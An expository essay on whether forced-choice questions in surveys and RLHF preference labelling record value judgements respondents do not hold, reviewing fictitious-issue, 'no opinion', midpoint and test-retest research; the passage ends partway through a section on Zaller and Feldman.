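# Do forced-choice questions create value judgements that respondents do not hold?

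## What a forced answer can mean

A forced-choice question requires the respondent to pick one of the options on offer, with no way to reply "no opinion", call a tie or refuse. Pollsters, economists, psychologists and AI companies all use such questions to collect value judgements, meaning judgements that one thing is better, worse, more important or more acceptable than another. The format leaves no blanks in the results, but a person can answer without having had any judgement to report, and that answer is counted like any other.

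Suppose a town has money for one project and sends every resident a card: "Which would be better for the town? A: restore the wetland. B: repair the concert hall." Five residents tick A.

A birdwatcher who has argued for the wetland for years ticks A, reporting a judgement she already held. A shopkeeper had never compared the two projects. While reading the card, he remembers last spring's flood, thinks a wetland would soak up some of the water, and ticks A. This is a constructed preference, which a person forms while answering from whatever the question brings to mind. If the card had come the morning after a good concert, he might have ticked B.

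A teacher who has thought about both projects and finds them equally good is indifferent. That is a real judgement, although the card has no box for it. A violinist who walks by the marsh every morning cannot rank either project above the other, yet she does not think them equal. Her preferences are incomplete. One way to tell her from the teacher is to improve one option slightly. If the town adds a bench to the wetland plan, the teacher should now prefer the wetland, while the violinist still cannot rank the two. Incomplete preferences often arise in novel situations where people have not yet developed clear values, according to *A Computational Analysis of the Effect of Hard Choices*, and they tend to go with deliberate randomising. So the violinist may well toss a coin, and if the town asks again, her answers will look as careless as those of someone who never thought about the question.

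Some respondents have no view on the matter, such as a commuter who only sleeps in the town and ticks A because it comes first. His answer is a non-attitude. Taking the first acceptable answer to save effort, as he does, is called satisficing.

### Formats, and the labels that train AI models

Several question formats can be forced or unforced. A pairwise comparison shows two options and asks which is better. The town's card is one, and adding a third box for "about the same" would make it unforced. A ranking asks respondents to put three or more options in order. If it allows no ties, it forces an answer on every pair, so a ranking of five options contains ten forced comparisons. A Likert scale offers graded responses, usually from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

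AI developers have borrowed the Likert scale for comparing pairs of outputs, with grades that run from "A much better" to "B much better". In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert contrasts a five-point version that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point version that Anthropic used for its early Claude models. The eight-point version has no middle, so an annotator (a person paid or asked to judge the outputs of an AI model) can record that she barely prefers A but not that she has no preference.

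Developers use her judgement in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better, producing a preference label. Developers first train a reward model on many of these labels until it can score any response. This training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that relates the difference between two scores to the probability that one response is chosen over the other. They then train the language model to earn high scores. Lambert notes that developers use preferences where there is no right answer to check against, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. He adds that almost all developers reduce each comparison to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so even the strength of the annotator's preference is lost.

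A preference label, like other forced answers, may not reflect a preference the annotator holds. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF relies on the assumptions that each annotator has a preference between the responses and that the task captures it. They think both assumptions often fail on value-laden questions, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral, but probably hold where one response is plainly better. They sort labels into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, genuine preferences and measurement artefacts. The artefacts include cases where annotators understand the criterion differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one and emotionally supportive to another.

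Their scheme, which they do not claim is exhaustive, has no separate place for the teacher or the violinist. This omission matters when choosing a remedy. An annotator who finds two responses equally good has a judgement but no way to record it. A tie button would solve that problem, but it would not help an annotator who has misunderstood "helpful".

### Three claims that are easy to run together

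Someone who complains that forced choices "create" opinions may mean that the format draws answers from people who have no view, that it determines which way those people answer, or that the answer, once given, becomes a view the person holds. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

An example shows the difference between the first two. Suppose 100 residents return the card, but only 40 have a view, and those 40 favour the wetland by 30 to 10. If the other 60 tick at random, about 30 choose each project, and the wetland wins by about 60 to 40. The random ticks favour neither project, but they reduce the wetland's majority from 75% among people with a view to about 60% overall. Now suppose the 60 tick whichever box comes first. The wetland wins by 90 to 10 if its box is first and loses by 30 to 70 if its box is second. The number of people without a view is the same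 in every case, so an investigator who knew only that number could not tell how wrong the count was, or in which direction.

The claim about lasting effects is that answering can change what the commuter thinks afterwards. Having ticked A, he may begin to think of himself as someone who favours the wetland, and tell his neighbours so. If he does, he now holds the judgement, and answering the card caused it. To detect this, an investigator has to compare people who answered with similar people who were never asked. Empty answers can be detected just by offering "no opinion" and seeing who takes it, and effects on the direction of answers just by varying the order, wording or format.

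### Marks of a held judgement

Several signs would show that the birdwatcher holds her view and the commuter does not. Ghafouri and colleagues, drawing on the survey literature, list stability over time, consistency across equivalent wordings, success in predicting actual choices, and agreement with the person's related attitudes. Consistency across wordings extends naturally to consistency across formats, such as choosing and rating. The psychologists Baron and Leshner wrote in 2000 that a value is something its holder endorses on reflection, so another working mark of a held judgement is that the person defends it when someone questions it.

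None of these is enough alone. The commuter will look stable if he ticks the first box every year. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" could easily pass a retest while judging something other than what the developer asked about. A changed answer also does not prove that the earlier one did not reflect a real view, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

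Behaviour has causes besides values. Baron and Leshner observe that people may act against a value they hold and regret it. A resident who values the wetland, for example, may still stay in bed instead of helping the volunteers dig.

Defending an answer depends partly on practice. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, suggests that people may have trouble stating an environmental value because they have had few chances to express it, not because they lack one. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a good justification as proof of an existing preference. In his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic describes his own earlier experiments, in which participants adjusted pairs of options until they valued both equally, then had to choose between them in a later session. If the options had really been equally valuable to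 them, they might be expected to choose at random. Instead they tended to take the option that was better on the more important attribute, such as the baseball player with the higher batting average. Slovic's explanation is that such a choice is easy to justify. A person can therefore have a good reason for choosing one of two options even though she has said she values them equally.

It makes more sense, then, to look for agreement among several tests and to treat the result as a matter of degree. An answer that fails every test probably reflects no view the respondent holds. The shopkeeper's answer would fail some of them, but it still shows that floods matter to him.

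### How much is there to find

Researchers who ask people about their values disagree about how often respondents already hold the judgements they are asked for. At one extreme is the assumption that people have a ready value for every question a researcher might ask. Researchers then have to ask clearly and give respondents a reason to be honest, and if a small change of wording changes the answer, the wording was at fault. At the other extreme is the assumption that people have only a few basic values, about things like health, fairness or keeping promises, and must derive an answer to any specific question on the spot. Their answers should then change with the wording, because different wordings give them different starting points. An intermediate assumption is that people have stable views on some sides of an issue but have never combined them into an overall verdict.

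A researcher who assumes that respondents already hold values on the specific question will read too much into a casually ticked answer. Assuming that they hold only basic values may lead the researcher to dismiss convictions they have held for decades.

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, take a position near the basic-values end. They argue that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, and so must construct specific preferences from more basic values. Fischhoff (2006), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, divides answering a valuation question into steps. The researcher must specify the question, and the respondent must understand its terms, derive a specific value from more general ones, and express that value in a public form. An answer can go wrong at any of these steps, including the last,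 where the person has a value but the available form does not fit it.

A 1979 experiment illustrates a poor fit. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, describe how people judged the social seriousness of a death from each of 34 causes by saying how many times greater or smaller it was than a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, but the two groups gave nearly the same multipliers. The $1,000,000 group put a death from alcohol at 0.91 of the standard and the $10,000 group put it at 0.89, which implies social costs of about $910,000 and $8,900 respectively. Across the 34 causes, the groups' average multipliers correlated at 0.94.

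Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other explanations, but they argue persuasively that people had a reliable sense of which deaths were worse than others and no sense of what any of them was worth in dollars. A researcher who saw only the dollar figures might have concluded that respondents had no values about these deaths.

Where a question falls on the range seems to depend a good deal on experience. Gregory and colleagues describe a continuum of goods that runs from groceries, which people price every week, through cars and houses to endangered species, which have no market and for which the link between value and money may disappear. For goods like endangered species, they advise designing the survey openly as a way to build a value rather than treating it as a way to discover one.

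### The objection from revealed preference

Economists can reply that there is no inner judgement behind a forced answer for it to misreport. *Preferences as fairness judgments* describes a strictly behaviourist account in which preferences can be equated with choices. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, then the commuter, who was disposed to tick A and did, preferred A. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten explain in *Who Cares?* that, in the economists' approach, researchers can recover only rankings that they infer from observable choices between costly alternatives, and that forced-choice measurement follows from this. The approach is attractive because it avoids guesswork about what goes on in people's heads and makes respondents face trade-offs that they can ignore when a survey lets them support everything.

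Even on these terms, a forced answer can mislead. Cavaillé and colleagues describe choices that require people to give something up, which ticking a card does not. Economic theory also allows for indifference. In Slovic's definition, preferences are complete if, for any two options, a person prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent between them. The card has no box for indifference, so a tick for A shows at most that the person does not rank B above A. That is a weaker finding than the one the town will announce.

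A more serious problem is that dispositions to choose can change with the format of the question. *Trust me; I know what I am doing* gives the example of a patient who picks surgery over physiotherapy when she has to choose, yet would pay more for the physiotherapy. Slovic reports a 1993 experiment that asked people to choose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, and also to give a cash equivalent for each. The experiment found that 41% of respondents chose the air but put the higher price on the computer. The experimenters had predicted this, because choosing makes people look for reasons, and the nobler reasons favour clean air, whereas naming a price makes them think of what computers cost.

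Economic theory rules out such results by requiring procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same preference order. Slovic compares this to weighing. A pan balance and a sliding scale show the same object to be heavier, and that consistency is part of why we can say that objects have a weight. Here, choosing and pricing gave different orders for four people in ten. If a preference is a disposition to choose, these people had two opposing preferences, and a forced choice would have recorded only one. The reversal does not show which answer, if either, was mistaken, and Slovic cautions that it does not justify treating the choice as the "true" preference.

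A behaviourist can accept this and treat each disposition as specific to its format, so that these people prefer clean air when choosing and the computer when pricing, and neither answer is wrong. This position is consistent, but it strips the answers of most of their value, because a tick then shows only how a resident responds to that kind of card. The town wanted to know what residents would support in next year's budget, and the developer of a language model wants to know what people will value in conversations that no annotator has seen. Both need a disposition that carries over from one setting to another, and a single forced answer cannot show that it does.

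The behaviourist has a stronger case in markets. Slovic notes that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals between pairs of gambles, in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Respondents who fill in a card once face none of these conditions.

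## Ask about laws that do not exist, and offer "no opinion"

The most direct way to find out whether people answer without having a view is to ask them about something nobody can have a view on. In 1947 Sam Gill, a marketing research director, reported in the magazine *Tide* that he had asked Americans for their opinion of the Metallic Metals Act, which he had invented. Respondents could say that it would be a good move for the United States, that it was a good thing but should be left to the individual states, that it was all right for foreign countries but not at home, or that it had no value at all. According to Gill, 70% gave an opinion.

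The 70% figure became a classic, but Gill's article did not describe the sample, give its size, or report how hard the interviewers pressed for an answer. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran many of the best-known experiments on question wording, could find no documentation of the study and concluded in 1981 that it was an anecdote.

Later studies found lower rates than Gill's. George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked Americans about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which never existed, and research at the University of Cincinnati has found that 20 to 40% of Americans will give an opinion on such fictitious issues. Schuman and Presser asked about real bills that almost nobody had heard of, and concluded that such answers were a significant source of error, though less common than Gill's figure suggested. In Britain, *Fictitious Issues Revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that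 a significant minority of the public would evaluate policy issues that did not exist.

Most people decline to judge a law they have never heard of, at least when they can. An interviewer will usually accept "I don't know" from someone who volunteers it. Respondents can't give that answer on a card with two boxes, so a larger share of the answers on such a card presumably reflects no actual opinion.

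It is less clear who gives these answers. Sturgis and Smith note that earlier American studies found them mostly among less educated people. In their own British data, people who said they were interested in politics were the most likely to evaluate an invented issue. Both patterns make sense if people answer partly to avoid embarrassment, because people who think of themselves as politically aware would be more embarrassed to admit that they had never heard of an act. UnHerd (2021) describes a similar study by Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green, who asked people whether they had heard of various new political parties, some of them fictitious, and found that people who followed politics closely were not always accurate. Their study measured recognition, not value judgements, but it also suggests that a researcher who keeps only the respondents who claim to follow a subject may be keeping some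 of the people most inclined to bluff.

### Guessing from the name

People who evaluate an invented law may be guessing from its name what it does and judging that, rather than answering at random, because they expect a question to be about something. Schuman and Presser thought respondents did this with obscure bills such as the Monetary Control Bill of 1979. Someone who had never heard of the bill might guess that it was meant to hold down inflation, and favour it out of a real worry about prices, even if the guess was wrong.

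In a more recent example, from December 2015, Public Policy Polling asked Americans whether they would support bombing Agrabah, the fictional city in Disney's *Aladdin*. Of those who took a side, most Republicans were in favour and most Democrats were against. Nobody had a view about Agrabah itself, but many evidently had one about American military action in places with names like that, or knew which answer people on their side would give.

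This reply is probably right about many of the answers. If so, those respondents are more like the shopkeeper who thought of floods than the commuter who ticked the first box. But if a newspaper reports that a quarter of the public supports a bill, and those people have misread the bill's name, the report is still wrong, however sincere they were. Guesses can also distort the result more than random answers would, because they tend to favour one side. If a bill has an attractive name, nearly everyone who guesses will support it.

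A researcher who suspects that respondents are guessing can ask them, after they answer, what they think the law would do. Their replies will show what the original answers were about, and the researcher may then be able to use those original answers as evidence of people's views on inflation or military action.

Researchers cannot use an invented law to measure how many people answer questions about a real law without having an opinion, because someone who bluffs about the Public Affairs Act may know a great deal about abortion or the minimum wage. For real issues, they compare answers to a question that offers "no opinion" with answers to the same question without that option.

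### Adding a "no opinion" box

The usual design is a split sample. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and ask both the same question, but offer only one group a "don't know" or "no opinion" option. In a stronger version, called a filter, they ask people whether they have an opinion before asking what it is. Because respondents are assigned at random, any difference between the groups' answers is due to the option or to chance.

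Schuman and Presser ran experiments of this kind in the 1970s. They found many "floaters", people who give an opinion when the question offers only opinions but say "don't know" when that is also an option. The balance between the two sides usually stayed about the same among those who still gave an opinion. Schuman and Presser admitted that they had only a rudimentary understanding of who the floaters were.

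Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, repeated the test online with 4,810 Americans. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and offered "don't know" to a random half. The other half were told they could skip any question, and did so 10 times out of 19,240 (0.05%). The half offered "don't know" chose it or skipped 2,868 times out of 19,240 (15%).

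Letting people skip a question is different from offering them "don't know". Pew Research Center reports in *How adding a 'Don't know' response option can affect cross-national survey results* that people skip questions much less often online than with an interviewer.

The share choosing "don't know" averaged 15% but varied widely by policy. It was between 6% and 13% on most policies, 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on whether to keep the federal estate tax. A majority wanted to abolish the estate tax when "don't know" was not offered, but when it was, "don't know" was the most common answer. Later in the survey the researchers repeated three of the questions and swapped the formats, so that people who had been able to say "don't know" now could not. One of them wrote to complain of having "absolutely no idea" about the tax and said the second answer should be considered "forced and therefore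 invalid".

### The case against offering it

Some people who move to "don't know" may still have a view. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) provide the main evidence for this in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*. They argue that the option can discourage people from doing the work needed to report an opinion they do have. It invites satisficing, since "no opinion" is always acceptable and takes no thought.

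They analysed nine experiments from three household surveys, carried out around 1990 in person and by telephone. People with the least education were the most likely to choose the "no opinion" option. People also chose it more often late in the interview, which suggests fatigue, because people do not lose their opinions during an interview.

If offering "no opinion" removes empty answers, the remaining answers should be of better quality. Krosnick and colleagues measured quality by how consistent people's answers were over time and how people responded to a deliberate change in the question. Leaving out the option did not make the answers worse on either measure. They concluded that offering it loses real opinions and gains nothing, and many survey organisations now leave it out. Dolnicar and Grün disagree for at least one kind of survey in their paper *Including Don't know answer options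 in brand image surveys improves data quality*.

The 2002 result is good evidence that some people who choose "no opinion" do have one, but weaker evidence that forcing a choice is harmless. Less educated people may choose "no opinion" to avoid effort or because they know less about the policy, and both explanations predict the same pattern. Even when an interviewer doesn't offer the option, people can still volunteer "I don't know", and some of those with no view do. They can't do this on a web form with two buttons, and they hardly ever skip the question even when the form allows it. The experiments from around 1990 therefore compared offering the option with leaving it unmentioned, and did not test refusing to accept it.

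Other evidence suggests that many people who say "don't know" mean it. Elkjær and Wlezien cite Luskin and Bullock (2011), who found that on factual questions the answer usually reflects a lack of knowledge rather than an attempt to hide something. On sensitive subjects, though, people can use it to conceal a judgement they do hold. Berinsky (2004) found that on racial integration the option let people avoid giving an answer that others would condemn.

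### Does the balance change?

The two explanations predict different results. The political scientist Philip Converse, who had seen people switch sides between interviews, thought that those without a view answer as if by tossing a coin. If so, removing the "don't know" option should push results towards 50–50, and people should be less sure of their answers. If the people who choose that option are mostly satisficers with opinions like everyone else's, the split should not change.

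Elkjær and Wlezien found that people who answered despite being offered "don't know" were surer of their answers than people who were not offered it. The difference was small on the minimum wage and large on the estate tax. One would expect this if the least sure people had chosen "don't know", but it does not show whether those people had a weak opinion or none.

When the "no opinion" option was missing, the balance between support and opposition shifted towards 50–50 by an average of one percentage point, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The largest shift was three points, on vaccine mandates. These results are reassuring for someone who only wants to know which side is ahead among people willing to take one.

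The steady balance is much less informative about whether the extra answers were real. Suppose 15% of people have no view and the other 85% split 70 to 30. If everyone in the 15% tosses a coin, the overall result is 67 to 33. The guessing shifts the result by only three points, and it would not shift it at all if people with views were evenly divided. We would therefore expect a steady balance if the extra answers came from satisficers, and a nearly steady one if they were random. The same applies to the steady balance in Schuman and Presser's experiments.

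People who know little about politics should be more likely to guess when forced to choose. Elkjær and Wlezien asked five factual questions and looked separately at the 18% of respondents who got at most one right. Offering a "don't know" option noticeably changed this group's results on several policies. They split almost evenly on the estate tax when they had to choose, but when they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who still answered wanted to keep it. With the option, their support was about seven points higher for legal abortion and between five and six points higher for an infrastructure bill. The best-informed respondents' results barely changed on any of these policies.

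The study made eight such comparisons, so any one of these shifts might be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to have produced three of that size. On capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates, the poorly informed did not move in the predicted direction, perhaps because they had some rule of thumb to go by. On infrastructure and abortion, though, the shift was large enough to reverse whether the well informed or the poorly informed appeared more supportive. A forced-choice question can therefore measure a country's overall opinion almost correctly while misrepresenting how groups within it differ.

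### The middle of the scale

A midpoint on a Likert scale lets people with no view avoid taking a side, but it doesn't distinguish them from people with a balanced view, who also choose "neither agree nor disagree". Someone who thinks the prime minister is doing a middling job and someone who has never thought about it would both give that answer to the statement that she is doing a good job.

For *Middle alternatives revisited* (2014), Sturgis, Roberts and Smith surveyed 3,113 people in Britain face to face about three subjects that few people follow: the performance of the European Commission, Britain's place in nanotechnology, and whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers. Each respondent answered one question on a five-point scale. To find out what people meant by the midpoint, the interviewer then asked everyone who had picked it to choose between "I don't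 really have an opinion on this issue", "I have an opinion which is right in the middle on this issue" and neither. People who chose neither explained their answer in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations.

| Subject | No opinion | Genuinely in the middle | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Genetically modified food | 69% | 26% | 5% |

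Most people who chose the midpoint had no opinion to report. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith call these answers "hidden don't knows". On the question about the European Commission, 46% of the people who gave a hidden don't know were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who openly said "don't know". That fits the idea that people use the midpoint to save face, and matches the British finding on invented issues.

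Adding "don't know" to the scale did not fix this. In a second survey, a random half of respondents saw that option on the card. For the European Commission, "don't know" answers rose from 24% to 31%, but the midpoint stayed at about 24%. The extra "don't know" answers came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. For genetically modified food, the option made no difference. People who choose the midpoint because they have no opinion apparently still choose it when "don't know" is on the card.

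The exact percentages warrant some caution. The follow-up also offers a short list of answers, and "I don't really have an opinion" is an easy one to give. Someone like the violinist, who has thought hard about both sides and cannot rank them, has no obvious place on the list and might well pick it. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith also chose obscure subjects on purpose, and they expect fewer hidden don't-knows on familiar ones. Even so, the errors would have to be very large for most of these midpoint answers to be neutral.

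Counting hidden don't-knows as neutral answers can affect conclusions about causes as well as totals. When the researchers treated every midpoint answer as neutral, men appeared significantly more satisfied with the European Commission than women. After they removed the hidden don't-knows from the scale, the difference was no longer significant, partly because the analysis included fewer people.

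Some researchers remove the midpoint or press people who choose it to take a side. *Middle alternatives revisited* describes a study by Malhotra and colleagues (2009) that asked midpoint respondents which way they leaned. Using those leanings did not make the answers agree any better with other measures of the same attitude.

Pressing neutral respondents to choose can also change which side has more support. In *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*, Cobb and Nance (2011) asked 663 adults in North Carolina whether the United States should join more agreements like the North American Free Trade Agreement. The state had lost hundreds of thousands of manufacturing jobs since that agreement. At first, 51% said they were neutral, and slightly more people were opposed than in favour. When Cobb and Nance pressed the neutral respondents to choose, a majority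 of the whole sample came out in favour.

Most of the people who made up that majority had not thought about trade. Among respondents who said they thought about it often or a lot, opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one. Cobb and Nance suggest that people without a view may take their cue from the question's wording, and "free trade" sounds pleasant. Unlike on the estate tax, the extra answers on trade leaned one way. Cobb and Nance acknowledge that the survey did not randomly assign people to different formats, but it pressed the same respondents, which shows the effect of pressing well enough.

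Cobb and Nance also tried to confirm that the thoughtful respondents had real attitudes, by checking whether their opinions matched their votes. One candidate for the Senate favoured free trade and the other opposed it. Among people who had not thought much about trade, 34% of free trade's supporters and 80% of its opponents planned to vote for the free-trade candidate, the opposite of what their opinions would predict. Cobb and Nance say that the thoughtful voted more correctly, but among those who had thought about trade, the figure was 61% for both supporters and opponents, so their opinion of trade did not predict their vote. Saying that one has thought about an issue is therefore not enough to show that one's opinion of it guides what one does, though these opinions may still have been real, because people choose senators for many reasons.

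### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

Agree-disagree scales have another weakness. Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which psychologists call acquiescence. They may do this out of politeness or deference to the person who seems to have written the statement. They may also be satisficing, by looking for a reason to agree and stopping when they find one.

Reversing a statement can reveal whether some people agree regardless of its content. Schuman and Presser asked one random group of Americans whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked another group whether they agreed with the reverse. A majority of each group agreed. Since the groups differed only by chance, some people must have been ready to agree with either statement, even though the two contradict each other.

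If the town's card asked residents whether they agreed that "The wetland would be better for the town than the concert hall", those who agree with anything would distort the count just as those who tick the first box do, because they would all be counted as supporting whichever project the statement favoured.

Researchers often try to cancel out acquiescence by mixing statements that point in opposite directions and averaging the answers. This works for the group's average but less well for individuals, because a person who agrees with everything gets a middle score and looks like a moderate. Asking directly which project is better avoids the problem, since there is no statement to agree with, but it brings back the forced choice.

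### "Would not vote"

Environmental economists have tested a "no opinion" option in contingent valuation surveys, in which researchers describe a public programme, such as protection against oil spills, and ask whether the respondent would vote for it if it raised her taxes by a stated amount. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel of prominent economists whether such surveys were reliable enough to use in assessing damages. In 1993 the panel recommended, among other safeguards, that researchers offer a "no answer" option alongside "for" and "against", and ask people who chose it to explain why.

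Richard Carson and colleagues tested the recommendation in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (1998). In a survey about preventing another spill in Alaska, they offered some respondents a "would not vote" option and compared the results with those of the ordinary two-way question. When they counted "would not vote" as a vote against, the results and the estimates of what people would pay were the same as without the option.

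Whether this result supports forced choice depends on how one counts. Suppose 100 people split 50 to 50 when they have to vote, but 15 of the opponents would rather not vote. If they are given that option, the result is 50 for, 35 against and 15 not voting. Support is still half of everyone asked, but it is now 59% of those who vote. An economist who wants a cautious estimate of the programme's value can safely use the forced question, but a researcher who wants to know how many people object to the programme cannot, because some people vote against it only when they have no other way to avoid saying yes.

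The people who moved do not seem to have been choosing at random, since about half of them would then have voted for the programme in the two-way version. Voting against a tax is a natural default for someone who is unsure, since it leaves everything as it is. Some of them may instead have judged that the programme was not worth the money and found "would not vote" a more comfortable way to say so. The totals fit either account, which is a good reason to follow the panel's advice and ask people to explain their answers.

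### When many people take the option, and when few do

If many people choose "no opinion" when it is offered, as they did on the estate tax, forcing a choice exaggerates how many people hold an opinion. It would be wrong to report that a majority wants the tax abolished when the most common response is to say they don't know. Some people who choose "no opinion" may still have a view, so a researcher can ask which way they lean, keep their answers separate, and check whether they resemble everyone else's. In North Carolina the answers differed, and combining the two groups produced a majority that included few thoughtful people.

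If few people choose "no opinion", whether the rest hold real views depends on the subject. Relatively few Americans said "don't know" about abortion, and 98% of those who answered said they were fairly or extremely sure, so it is reasonable to believe that most of them had a view. On an unfamiliar subject, low use of the option is weaker evidence, since people may be choosing the midpoint instead, guessing from a name or avoiding the embarrassment of admitting they don't know. One check is to include an invented law in the same questionnaire, with the same "no opinion" box. If a quarter of respondents evaluate the invented law anyway, low use of the box for a real but obscure law is very little evidence that they have views on it.

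Even if no respondent gives an opinion on the invented law, the "no opinion" box can identify only people who know they have no opinion and are willing to say so. The shopkeeper would not tick it, because by the time he reaches the boxes he has remembered the flood and prefers the wetland, and as far as he can tell he has an opinion like anyone else's.

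## Ask the same question again

The shopkeeper who remembers a flood today may remember a good concert next month. If the town sends him the same card again and he ticks a different box, though nothing about either project has changed, this suggests that at least one of his answers did not come from a settled view. Test-retest agreement is the share of questions that a person answers the same way the second time. Unlike a "no opinion" box, it does not rely on people knowing, or admitting, that they have no opinion.

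Philip Converse made this test famous. Interviewers from the University of Michigan asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, on subjects such as foreign aid, school desegregation and federal housing. Converse reported in 1964 that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so. The respondents' party loyalties were far more stable.

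Converse found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their 1958 answers did. People can change their minds in two years, but that would not explain this pattern. If opinions had drifted, the 1960 answers should have looked more like the 1958 answers than the 1956 ones, because there had been less time for drift.

Converse proposed that, on any given question, some people hold a fixed view and report it every time, while the rest answer at random. On this model, if 65% of people take the same side both times they are asked, 30% have a view. The other 70% answer at random, and half of them, or 35% of the public, take the same side twice by chance.

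Converse tested the model on the question he thought most remote from people's lives, whether the government should leave services such as electric power and housing to private business. According to the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so the correlation between their 1958 and 1960 answers should be zero, meaning that one set of answers would not help predict the other. (A correlation of 1 would mean that it predicted the other perfectly.) The people who had not switched would be a mixture of those with fixed views and those who had guessed the same side twice, and he calculated that their correlation should be 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

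Converse concluded that fewer than 20% of Americans had a real view on that question. The other questions fitted less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had truly changed their minds. In 1970 he called the random answers "non-attitudes". He thought that different people guessed on different questions, so someone who cared about civil rights might have no view on foreign aid.

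### Two explanations that fit the same answers

The fit on the private-business question is impressive, but a very different public could have produced the same result. Suppose the town sends its card twice and 75% of residents tick the same box both times. Perhaps half of them have fixed views and the other half answer at random, so that all of the first half and 50% of the second give matching answers. Or perhaps everyone leans towards one project or the other, in equal numbers, and ticks the box they lean towards about 85.4% of the time. A person's two answers then match if both follow the lean or both go against it, which has a probability of 0.854² + 0.146², or about 75%.

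In the first town half the residents have no view at all. In the second everyone has a leaning and nobody has a fixed view. A third card would not help the town find out which it was dealing with:

| Number of times asked | Never change: half fixed, half tossing coins | Never change: everyone leans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 56% | 53% |
| 5 | 53% | 45% |
| 10 | 50% | 21% |

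When people answer three times, each possible sequence of ticks is as common in one town as in the other. In each town, 25 people in 100 switch between the first card and the second, and half of those switch back on the third. Converse found the same zero correlation among people who had switched. It occurs in the second town because someone who leans towards the wetland is just as likely to tick A and then B as B and then A, so the order doesn't help predict what she will tick next. Converse's result is good evidence against widespread conversion, since converts would have stayed on their new side. It is much weaker evidence that the people who switched had no leaning.

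The two towns begin to look different when each person answers four times. The shares who never change are still close, but about 19% of the first town would split their answers 2–2, compared with about 9% of the second, and a hundred or so respondents would usually be enough to reveal that difference. With ten answers each, about a third of the first town would split 5–5 or 6–4, compared with about 5% of the second, and fifty respondents would be plenty. Political surveys almost never ask anyone the same question ten times, so the argument about Converse's data has largely been about which assumptions to make.

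### Blaming the question

Christopher Achen, a political scientist, argued in 1975 that answers changed between interviews mainly because the questions were vague. Someone with a steady opinion may understand a vague question slightly differently each time and choose a different answer. On this view, an answer is a true opinion plus some random error, so the correlation between answers in two interviews underestimates how steady the opinions are.

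With three interviews, researchers can estimate the error and remove it. The simplest correction treats the correlation between two interviews as reliability (how closely answers track opinions) multiplied by stability (how closely opinions at one time track opinions at another). Suppose the correlation is 0.4 between each pair of interviews. Reliability is then 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.4, or 0.4, and stability is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, or 1. Converse took correlations that do not fall over time as a sign of guessing, but under this correction they are a sign that opinions did not change at all.

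Achen found very stable opinions after making a correction of this kind, and Robert Erikson reached a similar conclusion in 1979. Achen also found that educated and politically interested people gave answers about as unstable as everyone else's, which is hard to explain if ignorance causes the instability. Converse had anticipated the complaint about bad questions. He had looked at people who raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview, and found that their answers to the standard question on that issue were much steadier, almost as stable as party loyalty. The question therefore seemed to work well enough for people who cared about the issue.

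A more basic limitation is that the correction assumes everyone has an opinion underneath the error. If the commuter tosses a coin each time, his answers fit a true opinion exactly halfway between the two projects, plus a great deal of error. Since that supposed opinion never changes, the correction counts it as perfectly stable. We therefore can't infer from high corrected stability that a respondent had an opinion at all.

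In 2008, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder instead averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. Averaging tends to cancel out random errors, and the averages became steadier as the researchers added questions, eventually becoming nearly as stable as party loyalty. They also predicted how people voted much better than single answers did. If the answers had been only noise, the averages would have been noise too, so this is strong evidence that most people have real attitudes behind their answers to political questions.

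The views respondents bring to a question may still be much more general than the question. Suppose residents answer twenty questions of the form "nature or culture?", and their answers to any one question have a correlation of only 0.2 with their answers to any other, or to the same question a year later. Their averages across all twenty would have a correlation of 0.83 from one year to the next. The town could be fairly confident that a particular resident tends to favour nature, and still know very little about whether she would pick this wetland over this concert hall. Averaging can therefore make unreliable answers useful for measuring people's general outlook, but it helps much less in finding out what they think about a particular proposal.

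### Torn between reasons

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered another explanation in 1992. They argued that most people have a collection of often conflicting considerations on each issue rather than a finished opinion, and answer a question from whichever ones come to mind. Those depend partly on what people have just been talking about or seen on the news.

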